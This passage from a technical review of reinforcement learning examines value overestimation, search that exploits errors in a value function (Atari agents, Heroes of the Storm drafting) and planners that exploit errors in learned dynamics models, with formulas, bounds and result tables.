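At $\gamma = 0.9$, the learned values still rise toward the goal, so an agent that follows them reaches it. But the differences between neighboring states are only 40% of their true size, so noise can reverse them more easily. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the learned values rise away from the goal, and all but the last exceed 1, the highest possible return. The order reverses when $\gamma$ is greater than $1/(1+c)$, here about 0.94.

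The table assumes the largest possible average bias at every step, but Thrun and Schwartz saw similar failures in a simulated robot that had to steer around an obstacle. Their best learning method failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. With one type of neural network, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no path was worth more than 1.

The problem also affected DQN, the deep network that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared its values with the rewards it went on to collect and found overestimation in all 49 games they tested. DQN still played *Pong* perfectly with slightly inflated values, but its scores in *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor* fell as its value estimates rose sharply. Overestimating every state equally would be harmless, but in practice the errors differ between states, and bootstrapping spreads those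 differences.

### Two estimates instead of one

Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the best next action and to score it. If an error makes an action look best, the same error inflates its score. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt separated the two steps by training two value functions, A and B, on separate experience. To update A, the method picks the action with the highest value under A and scores it with B. It does the reverse to update B.

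B's score is unbiased for whichever action A selects, but A sometimes selects a worse action, so the result can be too low. Suppose two actions are worth 0.6 and 0.5, and each function's score for each action is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The correct value of the state is 0.6.

| Score used for the next state | Average | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A's highest score | 0.625 | +0.025 |
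| B's score for A's choice | 0.575 | −0.025 |
| The lower of A's and B's scores for A's choice | 0.550 | −0.050 |

The last row resembles the rule in TD3, a 2018 algorithm for continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the forces on a robot's joints. There are too many possible actions to compare one by one, so a policy network learns to output an action that the value function, or critic, scores highly. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower score:

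$$r + \gamma \min\left(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\right)$$

where $a'$ is the policy's action. Even for an action chosen without regard to either score, the lower of two noisy scores is too low on average. Underestimation has a cost of its own, because an agent may never try a good action that it underrates.

Van Hasselt tested double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option of walking away, which is worth $0. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22 with one schedule of learning rates and at more than $9 with another. It overrated the bets by almost the same amount but did not overrate walking away, so the agent would have kept gambling. Double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner.

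For Atari, van Hasselt and colleagues made a small change to DQN, which already kept an older copy of its network to compute targets. They used the current network to choose the action and the older copy to score it. The two networks share much of their error, so this removes only part of the bias. With every other setting unchanged, the median score across the 49 games still rose from 93.5% to 114.7% of the human level. Scores fell in some games, including *Centipede*, which went from 63% to 21%.

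### When experience corrects the error

An agent that learns by acting has some protection against overestimation. Van Hasselt points out that an agent that usually takes its highest-rated action tries overrated actions more often, which can reduce the bias. When the agent tries an action, the real reward and next state replace a guess in the target, so condition E fails.

The correction can be slow because the target still includes an estimate for the next state. In roulette, every bet leads back to the same table. If every bet is valued at $22.65 and the discount factor is 0.95, the average target for the next update is still $21.46. Experience corrects values fastest near the end of an episode, where little is left to estimate, and the correction then spreads to earlier states.

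An agent that learns from a fixed dataset gets no such correction. Suppose the dataset shows a robot walking but never jumping. The value function still assigns a score to jumping, and if that score is too high, the maximum selects it. The agent cannot test the score by jumping, so the error remains and spreads to the values of earlier states. Offline methods therefore often restrict the policy to actions in the data or lower the scores of other actions.

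### Planners that collect their own data

A planner may not correct its errors even if it keeps acting and learning, and TD-MPC2 shows why. TD-MPC2 controls simulated robots with a learned dynamics model, a value function and a policy. At each step, it samples 512 action sequences, each three steps long, some from the policy and the rest at random. It scores each sequence by its predicted rewards plus the value of the last predicted state, samples new sequences around the best 64, and repeats this several times. It then carries out the first action of a high-scoring sequence. The value function has the same role here as at a leaf in tree search, although the sequences do not form a tree.

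The planner chooses the actions, but the value function learns from the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where $\pi(s')$ is the action that the policy would take. The policy learns to prefer actions with high scores, including overrated ones. If the policy controlled the robot, it would take these actions and the program would learn from the results. The planner often does something else, so the policy's preferred actions can remain off support, in a region where the training data contain few or no examples. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compare this to learning from a fixed dataset, even though new data keep arriving.

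They illustrate the difference with a small network of states in which one end state is overrated. A greedy agent goes straight to that state and discovers its true value. A planner that looks one step ahead instead takes another route with a large known reward. This decision is right, but because the planner doesn't visit the overrated state, the error remains and misleads it when it later starts from a different place.

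Lin and colleagues measured TD-MPC2's overestimation by comparing the value of starting states with the average return from 100 episodes played by the policy.

| Task | Dimensions of each action | Error in value |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

The percentages probably exaggerate the problem for planning. The policy collects little reward on the hardest tasks, so any error is large as a percentage, and the planner usually does better than the policy. Still, the error on the hardest tasks did not shrink as training continued. In the running task, looking three steps ahead instead of one made the error grow faster at first but more slowly later.

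Their remedy changes only how the policy learns. The policy maximizes

$$\overline{Q} + \alpha\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\overline{\log \mu}$$

where the bars mark averages over the policy's own actions, $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy (a measure of how varied its actions are), and $\mu$ is the probability that the planner gave to an action, stored with the data. The second term encourages variety, and the third favors actions that the planner was likely to take. The targets then mostly ask about actions for which there are data. Overestimation fell sharply in all four tasks. The average score on a set of humanoid tasks more than doubled, although the gain on seven easier tasks was slight. In two tasks, a policy that only imitated the planner and ignored the value function did almost as well, which suggests that staying close to the data matters most.

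### Imitating the planner or lowering the scores

In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) measured overestimation against the planner's own returns, a more relevant comparison. They added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, which learns a similar dynamics model but normally acts directly from its policy. Scores fell in 16 of 17 tasks. The same planner improved TD-MPC2 in 12 of the 17, although the two programs' models were about equally accurate. Adding the planner to MR.Q increased overestimation in nearly every task, and overestimation was lowest in the one task where the planner helped.

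This is only a correlation, so they also reduced the overestimation directly. Their program, MRS.Q, extends TD3's rule from two value functions to ten and uses the lowest estimate in both training and planning. The scores below are averages over groups of tasks, and the units differ between rows.

| Tasks | MR.Q without planning | MR.Q with planning | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
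| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Humanoid with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q includes a few other changes, but going back to two value functions lowered performance by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the humanoid with hands, so the minimum accounts for much of the improvement. On the Control Suite, planning was still slightly worse than not planning.

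Chang and colleagues doubt that imitating the planner is enough, because its actions change quickly during training. MRS.Q outscored TD-M(PC)² in all four groups. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) addresses a related problem. Stored planner actions become outdated, but rerunning the planner on old states can produce new actions on which the networks have had little training. EfficientTDMPC therefore reruns the planner with a penalty on actions whose returns are uncertain.

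Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, separate two sources of error. If $V$ is the learned value, $V^p$ the true value of following the policy and $V^\pi$ that of following the planner, then

$$V - V^\pi = (V - V^p) + (V^p - V^\pi)$$

When the planner is better than the policy, the second bracket is negative, which makes the value too low for the planner. Any overestimation must therefore come from the first bracket, the error in estimating the policy's own value. Ye and Elsheikh reduce the mismatch with a more flexible policy, which can represent several distinct good actions instead of a single cluster. In the humanoid running task, their method's average error after two million steps was 6.8%. The error was 75.9% for BMPC, which *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes as imitating the planner, and 29.4% for BOOM, which combines imitation with maximizing value. These are absolute errors,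 so they do not show whether the values were too high or too low.

Values can also be too low outside the training data. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that in a dog-running task, TD-MPC2's value networks underestimated the actions of BMPC's stronger policy, and underestimated them far more when TD-MPC2 had trained without its planner. However, a policy that maximizes value will select overrated actions over underrated ones.

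### Learning from final results

AlphaZero's value network learns from the final results of games, so its targets contain no estimates and no maximum over them. Thrun and Schwartz had already recommended in 1993 that targets include more real rewards to reduce overestimation. AlphaZero also uses search to play its training games, so its value network learns how well the program plays with search, which avoids the mismatch in TD-MPC2.

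Final results are noisy targets because a player can lose from a good position through a mistake many moves later. Boige and colleagues found that bootstrapping from one-move maxima does not always do worse than training on final results in board games.

Game results also correct the network only on positions like those in its self-play games. During a search, AlphaZero evaluates many positions that neither side would allow in self-play, so no game result directly tests its values for them.

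## Does search go where the value function is wrong?

Search can harm decisions only if the evaluator scores some poor options above good ones (condition B) and more search reaches more of those overrated options (condition C). Two studies measured how far search moves from the evaluator's training data and how wrong the evaluator is there. One added search to Atari agents and the other used search to pick teams for an online game, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

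### Atari agents that play worse with search

In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) added search to agents that had been trained without it. The agents were published copies of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN that outscores people in many Atari games. Rainbow normally estimates the value of each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. With search, the program tried every sequence of one to four actions, added the rewards along the way to the network's value for the final state, and took the first action of the sequence with the highest total. It ran the sequences in a copy of the game, so the future states and rewards were exact.

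Search nevertheless often lowered the agents' scores, in some cases to the level of random play. Scores fell most with one step of lookahead, and more in *Frostbite* than in the other games. Since the simulator was exact, the errors had to come from the values. The planner that Chang and colleagues added to MR.Q also lowered its score, by 757 points out of a possible 1,000 in a task where a humanoid has to stand.

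In one example from *Breakout*, the ball is falling and the paddle has to move left. Without search, the network correctly gives "left" the highest value. With one step of lookahead, the state after moving left gets the lowest value, so the program moves right. Hallak and colleagues explain that this low value is accurate, because the agent is about to lose. The states after other actions get higher values only because the agent rarely reached them late in training, when it nearly always moved left in such situations. The network gives such unfamiliar states values closer to its overall average.

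To test this explanation, they measured the Bellman error, which is the difference between the network's value for an action and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Over 200 episodes, the error for the agent's own choice was 1.5 times smaller than for other actions in *Breakout* and 2 times smaller in *Frostbite*. One step of search chose the same action as the agent alone in 18% of states in *Breakout* and 1.96% in *Frostbite*. Random choice would have agreed with the agent more often, about 25% of the time with *Breakout*'s four actions and 5.6% with *Frostbite*'s eighteen.

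Unequal errors can explain agreement this low, because the actions with the noisiest value estimates are the most likely to look best. Suppose that all actions in a state are equally good and that errors are normally distributed. Suppose also that, compared with the error for the agent's own action, errors are 1.5 times as large for the three unfamiliar actions in *Breakout* and twice as large for the seventeen in *Frostbite*. The search would then choose the agent's own action about 20% of the time in *Breakout* and 0.5% in *Frostbite*.

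A value function can also overrate bad states because its training data left them out. Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, trained value functions on solutions to puzzles. In Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes into place, one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Solutions contain no such dead ends, so the network is never trained to give them low values. Dead ends made up 22% of what Monte Carlo tree search encountered, compared with 9% for a method that plans several moves at a time and relies less on the value function.

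### Penalizing unfamiliar actions

Hallak and colleagues designed a correction based on the optimizer's curse. Their model assumes that leaf errors average zero, with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ if the sequence starts with the action the agent would have taken and a larger $\sigma_e$ if it starts with any other action. With $A$ actions and a search of depth $d$, there are $A^{d-1}$ leaves below the agent's choice and $A^d - A^{d-1}$ below the other actions. The highest score among the other actions is therefore more inflated, because it comes from more leaves and those leaves are noisier.

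At depth 1, the agent's choice leads to a single leaf, so selection doesn't inflate its score. In *Breakout*, with $\sigma_o = 1$ and $\sigma_e = 1.5$, the highest of the other three scores is too high by 1.27 on average. In *Frostbite*, with $\sigma_e = 2$ and seventeen other actions, the highest of the other scores is too high by 3.59 on average, which is consistent with the larger loss in that game.

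The correction subtracts an estimate of this extra inflation from every action except the agent's own. It uses Bellman errors in place of the unknown standard deviations. If $\delta_o$ is the Bellman error of the agent's choice and $\delta_e$ the average for the other actions, the penalty is

$$\gamma^d\left[\sqrt{\ln A}\,\left(\delta_e\sqrt{d} - \delta_o\sqrt{d-1}\right) - \frac{\delta_e - \delta_o}{\sqrt{8}}\right]$$

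With four actions, two steps of lookahead, $\delta_o = 1$ and $\delta_e = 1.5$, another action has to lead by about 1.14, before discounting, to replace the agent's choice. The search already computes these Bellman errors, so the correction adds almost no computation and requires no retraining.

Hallak and colleagues tested five games, with 200 episodes per setting. With the correction, search beat the unaided agent even at depth 1, and scores kept rising with depth. At depth 4 they more than doubled, and in *BeamRider* they rose about fivefold. The exception was *Asteroids*, where uncorrected search did just as well.

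These gains support the theory less than they seem to, because the researchers multiplied the penalty by a constant and tuned it. A very large constant means the agent's own action is always kept, so tuning protects against doing much worse than the agent alone. The theory also assumes that errors average zero, but in the *Breakout* example the network systematically overrates some unfamiliar states.

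Bellman error is also an imperfect stand-in for true error, because it measures only whether the network's estimates are consistent with each other. In van Hasselt's roulette example, the estimated value of a bet is more than $22 too high but differs from its average target by only $1.19.

The theory also does not fully explain why one step of search is worst. Hallak and colleagues point to discounting, which makes leaf values count for less in a deeper search. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a leaf value four steps away still has 96% of its weight. Deeper search could also do better because it includes exact rewards from more steps, or because it can return to familiar states after an unusual first action. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

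### Training with the search

If unfamiliar states cause the problem, an agent that searches throughout training should be less affected, because it visits the states the search leads to. Hallak and colleagues trained DQN agents this way, without the correction, and stopped each run after two days on the same hardware.

| Game | DQN without search | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
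| Asteroids | 1,664 | 2,093 | 2,613 | 4,794 | 17,929 |
| Breakout | 377 | 385 | 581 | 420 | 620 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,398 | 1,644 | 2,923 | 3,498 | 4,021 |
| Space Invaders | 1,132 | 675 | 1,602 | 2,132 | 2,550 |
| Video Pinball | 163,720 | 229,129 | 244,052 | 442,347 | 345,742 |

At depth 4, search beat ordinary DQN in all five games, although the slower search left time for only about 1 million frames of training instead of 30 million. Search at depth 1 was still worse than no search in two games. The comparison somewhat favors search, because ordinary DQN had no access to the simulator.

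Acting with search does not remove every mismatch, because the training targets may still refer to actions that the search would not choose, as in TD-MPC2. Hallak and colleagues therefore also tried using the value found by the tree search as the target. At depth 4, this raised the score in *Space Invaders* from 1,452 to 2,550 but lowered it in *Asteroids* from 17,929 to 15,434. The table shows the better result of the two methods for each game and depth.

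### Rare teams in *Heroes of the Storm*

Segan and colleagues had the same worry in their study of drafting. Before a match of *Heroes of the Storm*, two teams take turns banning six characters, called heroes, and picking ten from a pool of 90. The researchers had 1.94 million logged drafts and trained a value function to predict the winner from the draft alone. It was right in 57.5% of held-out games, which is usefully better than chance given that matchmaking makes the games close and most of the outcome depends on play.

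Their drafting program uses an AlphaZero-style search. A network that imitates human players makes the opponent's choices and completes each draft, and the value function scores the finished teams. The search uses no real match results, so it cannot correct the score of an overrated team. The search trains a policy network, which can then draft on its own or guide a new search before each choice. A rule excludes teams that lack a basic role such as a healer.

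In the study, a team counts as rare if it contains three heroes who appeared together in fewer than 25 of the 3.73 million teams in the training data. Of the trained network's teams, 63% were rare, compared with about 5% of human teams. Methods other than search can also lead away from the data. A simple program that always took the available hero with the best win rate produced rare teams 81% of the time.

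But most of the network's rare teams were barely rare. In 70% of them, the least common trio had appeared between 10 and 24 times in the training data, and only one of 17,200 teams contained a trio that had never appeared. The network also often chose the same few trios. One of them, Deathwing, Hogger and Samuro, had appeared 13 times in the training data and was the rarest trio in 22% of all the network's teams.

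### Checking the evaluator against later games

Segan and colleagues then checked whether the value function was less accurate for rare teams, using 260,539 later games that were not used in training. Simply comparing predictions with results would mostly reflect how strong the individual heroes are, so they wanted to isolate what the value function predicts about heroes working together.

Let $b$ be the chance of winning predicted from individual heroes, the map and the players' skill level, and let $p$ be the value function's prediction. The claimed effect of the combination is the difference in log-odds, $I = \operatorname{logit} p - \operatorname{logit} b$. They fitted

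$$\Pr(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\operatorname{logit} b + \alpha + \beta I\right)$$

where $\sigma$ converts log-odds back to a probability and $\alpha$ absorbs any overall shift. The calibration slope $\beta$ is 1 if the claimed effects are the right size, and below 1 if they are too large. Suppose the individual heroes suggest a 50% chance and the value function predicts 60%. With $\alpha = 0$ and a slope of 0.87, the real chance is 58.7%.

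The slope was 0.92 for rare teams and 0.87 for common ones, a difference within the margin of error. The value function therefore exaggerated the effect of combinations slightly, but no more for rare teams than for common ones. Six other definitions of rarity gave similar results, as did a test of models on games played four months or a year after their training data ended.

The clearest error was the optimizer's curse, the overestimate of about 1.4 points for the teams with the largest claimed combination effects. The overestimate was the same size for rare and common teams, but the figure for rare teams is much less certain (plus or minus about one point).

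There was also weak evidence that the value function overrated teams that were rare in the data. Teams with a trio of heroes that appeared only one to four times did about 1.8 points worse than expected. In Quick Match, a mode in which players choose heroes without a draft, the value function overrated rare teams by about one point.

The main weakness of the test is that people chose all these teams. Players may pick an unusual trio because they know how to play it, whereas the search picks one because the value function gives it a high score. Segan and colleagues acknowledge that the teams a search selects may therefore be overrated even if equally rare human teams are not. From their data, they estimate that the extra error on rare human teams is at most about 2 points.

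Their supplement includes a check on the hero combinations that search favors. In the training data, real teams with pairs of the seven heroes the network favors most won 0.36 points more often than the heroes' individual win rates predict, and teams with trios won 1.16 points more often. In later games, these advantages shrank to 0.09 and 0.75 points, neither clearly different from zero. This drop would be expected if the search had partly selected for luck in the training data.

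### Simulated worlds in which the truth is known

Nobody can measure the true value of an unplayed team from real games, so Segan and colleagues fitted a second model to the data. In this model, a team's strength is the sum of effects for its heroes, pairs and trios, adjusted for the map, the players' skill and the opposing heroes. Many different sets of values for these effects are plausible given the data. Each simulated world uses one set, plus small random effects for specific combinations, so every possible team has a fixed true chance of winning in that world. The researchers could also make rare teams worse than the data suggest and see what changed.

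The simulated worlds reproduced the calibration slopes and the 1.4-point overestimate quite closely, but by default they did not reproduce the poor results of the rarest teams. They also support the caveat about human choices. When the researchers refitted the model to results from a simulated world, its 90% uncertainty ranges contained the true value for 89% to 90% of teams chosen by people, but only 63% to 89% of teams chosen by search.

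The search lost an average of 1.6 points to the value function's errors across these worlds, with losses ranging from almost nothing to 6 points. The loss stayed about the same when the researchers made rare teams much worse, so most of it does not seem to come from rarity.

### The price of staying close to the data

When picks that create a rare trio were forbidden, the network lost 2.2 to 2.7 points in most versions of the worlds, more than the search lost from all the value function's errors. Even a search using every team's true value lost 3.0 points under this rule, because the rule excludes good teams as well as bad ones. Stricter limits caused larger losses, such as 5.0 points when every trio had to have appeared 100 times. The limit of 25 appearances would make up for its losses only if every rare team were about 4.5 points worse than the value function predicts, which is over twice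 the largest error consistent with the real games.

The network did better when it had trained under the same limit. The table shows how several methods changed the win rate in the main set of worlds, relative to the ordinary network.

| Method | Rare teams | Change in true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 63% | 0 |
| Rare trios forbidden in play | 0.8% | −2.6 points |
| Rare trios forbidden in training and play | 0.3% | +0.5 points |
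| The same, with a new search before each choice | 0.3% | +0.8 points |
| Offline learning, penalty on high values only | 66% | −12.8 points |
| Implicit Q-learning | 23% | −18.6 points |
| Conservative Q-learning | 14% | −19.4 points |

The two small gains are within the margin of error. A network trained without the limit has to use second choices that it never learned to make well, while a network trained with the limit learns which familiar teams are strong.

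The last three methods learn from the logged drafts without search. Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of actions that are missing from the data, and implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating such actions. Both stayed closer to human drafts and were far weaker. But they differ from the search in more than their caution, so caution doesn't explain the whole gap.

Segan and colleagues also tried lowering each score according to how much an ensemble of 20 value functions disagreed. This penalty hardly changed the search. Without the rule about roles, 71% of its teams were rare before the penalty and 71% to 72% were rare with it, and the penalty led to a loss of about 0.2 points.

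### Why the two studies disagree

The two searches differed greatly in how far they departed from what their networks had learned. In Atari, one step of lookahead changed the agent's choice in 82% of states in *Breakout* and 98% in *Frostbite*. In drafting, a new search of 200 simulations changed only 2% of the trained network's picks, because the network had already learned from searches of the same kind. The drafting network's training data also came from many players with different habits, whereas an Atari agent near the end of training mostly repeats its own choices.

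The drafting evaluator also has an easier task than Rainbow when the input is unfamiliar. It receives statistics about heroes, pairs and roles, and a trio that appeared 13 times consists of three pairs that may have appeared thousands of times. It also learns from real match results. Rainbow has to estimate the value of an unfamiliar screen from its pixels, and it learns from targets that include its own estimates.

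Another experiment by Segan and colleagues shows how much the value function matters. They built a flawed version whose input statistics included the results of the games it was learning to predict. This made it overconfident, with a calibration slope of 0.62 on other games, compared with 1.02 for the version without the flaw. They then trained drafting networks against each version and evaluated the teams with independent models trained on separate games.

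More search helped or hurt in the same game depending on the evaluator. With the flawed evaluator, raising the search from 200 to 800 simulations per choice during training lowered the average predicted win rate from 68.6% to 60.7% and raised the share of teams with a missing or overfilled role from 27% to 75%. With the sound evaluator, the same increase raised the predicted win rate by 1.6 points, and only 3% to 4% of teams had a missing or overfilled role.

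An ensemble did not solve the problem here either. Its four networks were trained on the same flawed statistics and made nearly the same mistakes, so their disagreement was a poor indicator of error.

Even the sound evaluator showed a small effect in the main experiment, which used all the training data. Increasing the number of simulations in training from 200 to 800 raised the evaluator's score for the network's teams from 72.3% to 75.1%. If its errors on these teams had resembled its errors on human teams, the scores from one group of independent models should have risen by about 1.6 points. Those scores did not rise, with a margin of error of 0.4 points.

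## Planners that exploit errors in a learned dynamics model

The Atari agents searched in a copy of the game, so only their value estimates could be wrong. A learned dynamics model can also mispredict the states and rewards that actions lead to. A planner that uses such a model can fail in two ways.

One problem is compounding error. The model bases each prediction on the previous one, so small mistakes accumulate along any path, even a random one. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it gets a whole 20-step path right only 67% of the time.

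Model exploitation occurs when a planner picks a path because the model is wrong about it. Suppose a robot's model of a building leaves out a wall that blocks the most direct route to the goal. Random paths rarely cross that spot, so the model does well when tested on them. But a planner that looks for the shortest route sends the robot into the wall.

Compounding error and model exploitation can each occur without the other, though longer predictions contain more errors for a planner to exploit. Compounding error can make a plan look better or worse than it is, while exploitation makes the selected plan look better, for the same reason as the optimizer's curse.

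### An agent that won only in its learned game

The best-known example comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Their agent played a scenario from the video game *Doom* in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained two networks on them, one to compress each screen image into 64 numbers and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent dies. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a small controller entirely inside this learned model of the game.

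In early experiments, the controller learned movements that, in some games, kept the monsters simulated by the model from shooting at all. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in *Doom* itself. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state as input, which made such tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber made their learned game harder to exploit by adding randomness. Its prediction network outputs a probability distribution over next states, and a temperature setting controls how randomly the game samples from it.

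| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in *Doom* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures were nearly perfect in the learned game but scored slightly worse in *Doom* than random play, which averages 210. The lowest temperature, 0.1, is a poor example of exploitation because the monsters in that learned game never shoot, whatever the agent does, so the controller did not have to find a flaw. At 1.15, the learned game was harder than *Doom*, and the controller trained in it did best in *Doom*.

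### The same model with a stronger optimizer

One way to isolate exploitation is to keep the model fixed and vary only the optimizer. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) did this in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft must land gently in a target area. They trained a dynamics model on 40,000 episodes, then used that model to train policy networks with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units. Larger networks can represent more complex behavior.

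Averaged over 40 runs, the score inside the model kept rising as the policy network grew, while the score in the actual game rose at first and then fell beyond about 250 units. Arumugam and colleagues call this planner overfitting, because it resembles a flexible statistical model fitting the noise in a small sample. The larger networks had more ways to exploit the model's errors. Compounding error alone would not explain the decline, since every policy trained in the same model.

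### Search depth with an exact model

The effect of search depth is easiest to see in a bound on the worst possible loss. Suppose first that the model is exact and that the value function is off by at most $e$ in any state. A planner that looks one step ahead can then misjudge each action by up to $\gamma e$, so it may choose an action that is $2\gamma e$ worse than the best one. If it does this at every step, the discounted losses add up to

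$$\frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}$$

This is a classic result by Singh and Yee, which Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020) restate in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*.

For deeper searches, *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) supplies the missing step. Searching $h$ steps ahead picks the same action as searching one step ahead with values that have already gone through $h-1$ exact backups. Each backup multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so $e$ becomes $\gamma^{h-1}e$ and the loss is at most

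$$\frac{2\gamma^h e}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 1$, this limit falls from 18 at depth 1 to about 7 at depth 10.

*Plan Online, Learn Offline*, by Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues, gives a smaller bound, with $1-\gamma^h$ in the denominator, for an agent that carries out all $h$ planned actions before planning again. An agent that replans after every action can make a new mistake each time, and in contrived cases it loses as much as the larger bound allows.

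Actual losses can be far below either limit. In a small problem about when to replace an engine, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calculates a one-step bound of 72.1 and an actual loss of 2.3. The bound also compares the planner with perfect play, so it doesn't guarantee that search beats the network's own choice. For example, one step of exact lookahead made the Atari agents worse, even though the bound still held.

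### When a learned model has a best depth

With a learned model, the score of a plan contains a second error. Let $m_h$ be the most that the model's mistakes can add to or subtract from the score of an $h$-step plan. The limit on the loss becomes

$$\frac{2\left(\gamma^h e + m_h\right)}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term shrinks with depth and the second grows. This does not always produce a best depth in between. In the analysis by Sikchi and colleagues, the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the error in the predicted distribution grows in proportion to the number of steps. If rewards are between 0 and $R$ and the leaf value can be as high as $R/(1-\gamma)$, their error terms add up to

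$$m_h = K\left(1-\gamma^h\right), \qquad K = \frac{\varepsilon\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The total, $\gamma^h e + (1-\gamma^h)K$, is a weighted average of $e$ and $K$, so deeper search lowers the limit if $e$ is larger than $K$ and raises it if $e$ is smaller. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $R = 1$ and $e = 1$, deeper search lowers the limit only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 1.1%.

A best intermediate depth appears when errors grow faster than this, as they can in robotics, where a small error in a predicted position often causes a larger one at the next step. Suppose that all rewards come after the end of the search, so only the leaf's score counts. A one-step prediction changes that score by at most 0.01, and each further step multiplies the existing error by 1.3 and adds another 0.01. Discounting applies to the model's error too, so

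$$m_h = \gamma^h \times 0.01 \times \frac{1.3^h - 1}{0.3}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 1$ as before, the limits are as follows.

| Search depth | Largest loss, exact model | Largest loss, learned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 12.9 |
| 11 | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| 15 | 4.1 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 17.8 |

The best depth is 11. If the one-step error were ten times smaller, the best depth would be 20 and the limit would fall to 4.0.

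Experiments also find that intermediate planning depths work best. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning depth of a trained planner on four simulated control tasks without changing its networks. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on all four. At 20 steps, the planner still beat its default setting on one task but scored 8.8% to 85.8% below it on the other three. Scores fell on those tasks even though the planner replans from a real observation after every action.

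Researchers who benchmarked model-based methods named this problem the planning horizon dilemma. *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists it among the problems its own tree-search agent does not solve.

### Shorter horizons when data are scarce

Using a smaller discount factor also shortens a planner's horizon. *POMRL* (2022) describes $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the effective planning horizon, which is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10 steps at 0.9. In 2015, Nan Jiang and colleagues showed that an agent with an inaccurate model can collect more reward if it plans with a smaller discount factor than the one used to evaluate it.

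Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment in random environments with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. They built models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short records of random behavior. An intermediate discount factor worked best, and its value rose as the model improved.

Jiang and colleagues' explanation is about selection as well as distance. Let $g$ be the discount factor used for planning, $R$ the largest reward and $n$ the number of times that the data include each action in each state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

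$$\frac{\gamma - g}{(1-\gamma)(1-g)}\,R \;+\; \frac{2R}{(1-g)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_g|}{\delta}}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the cost of being shortsighted. The second is the cost of an inaccurate model, and it depends on $|\Pi_g|$, the number of policies that could be optimal under some possible model.

At $g = 0$, the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The rewards are known, so only one policy is possible and the model's errors cannot affect it. As $g$ rises, more policies become possible, up to 1,024 in these environments. A longer horizon therefore works like a longer list of options in the optimizer's curse, because the planner uses a model with errors to choose between more policies.

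This bound is also pessimistic. Following it in these environments would mean ignoring the future entirely unless the data included each action in each state at least 50,000 times. In the experiment, planning ahead helped with far less data.

### Short rollouts from real states

Another approach is to use the model often but only for a few steps at a time. *When to Trust Your Model*, by Janner, Fu and colleagues, introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which uses a learned model to train a policy. MBPO starts each rollout, or sequence of predicted steps, from a real state the agent has visited. It follows the current policy for a few steps in the model and adds the results to the policy's training data. Because the rollouts start at many points in real episodes, together they cover long tasks without long predictions.

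In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward, MBPO worked best when the rollout length increased from 1 to 15 steps during training. Using one-step rollouts throughout worked nearly as well. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, although the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. In a task with a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million.

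Janner and colleagues also checked whether the policy exploited the model's errors. In Hopper, the policy's returns in the model closely followed its returns in the real environment. In the other tasks the model was less accurate, but it tended to underestimate returns, whereas exploitation would produce overestimates. They attribute the lack of exploitation to combining short rollouts with an ensemble of models.

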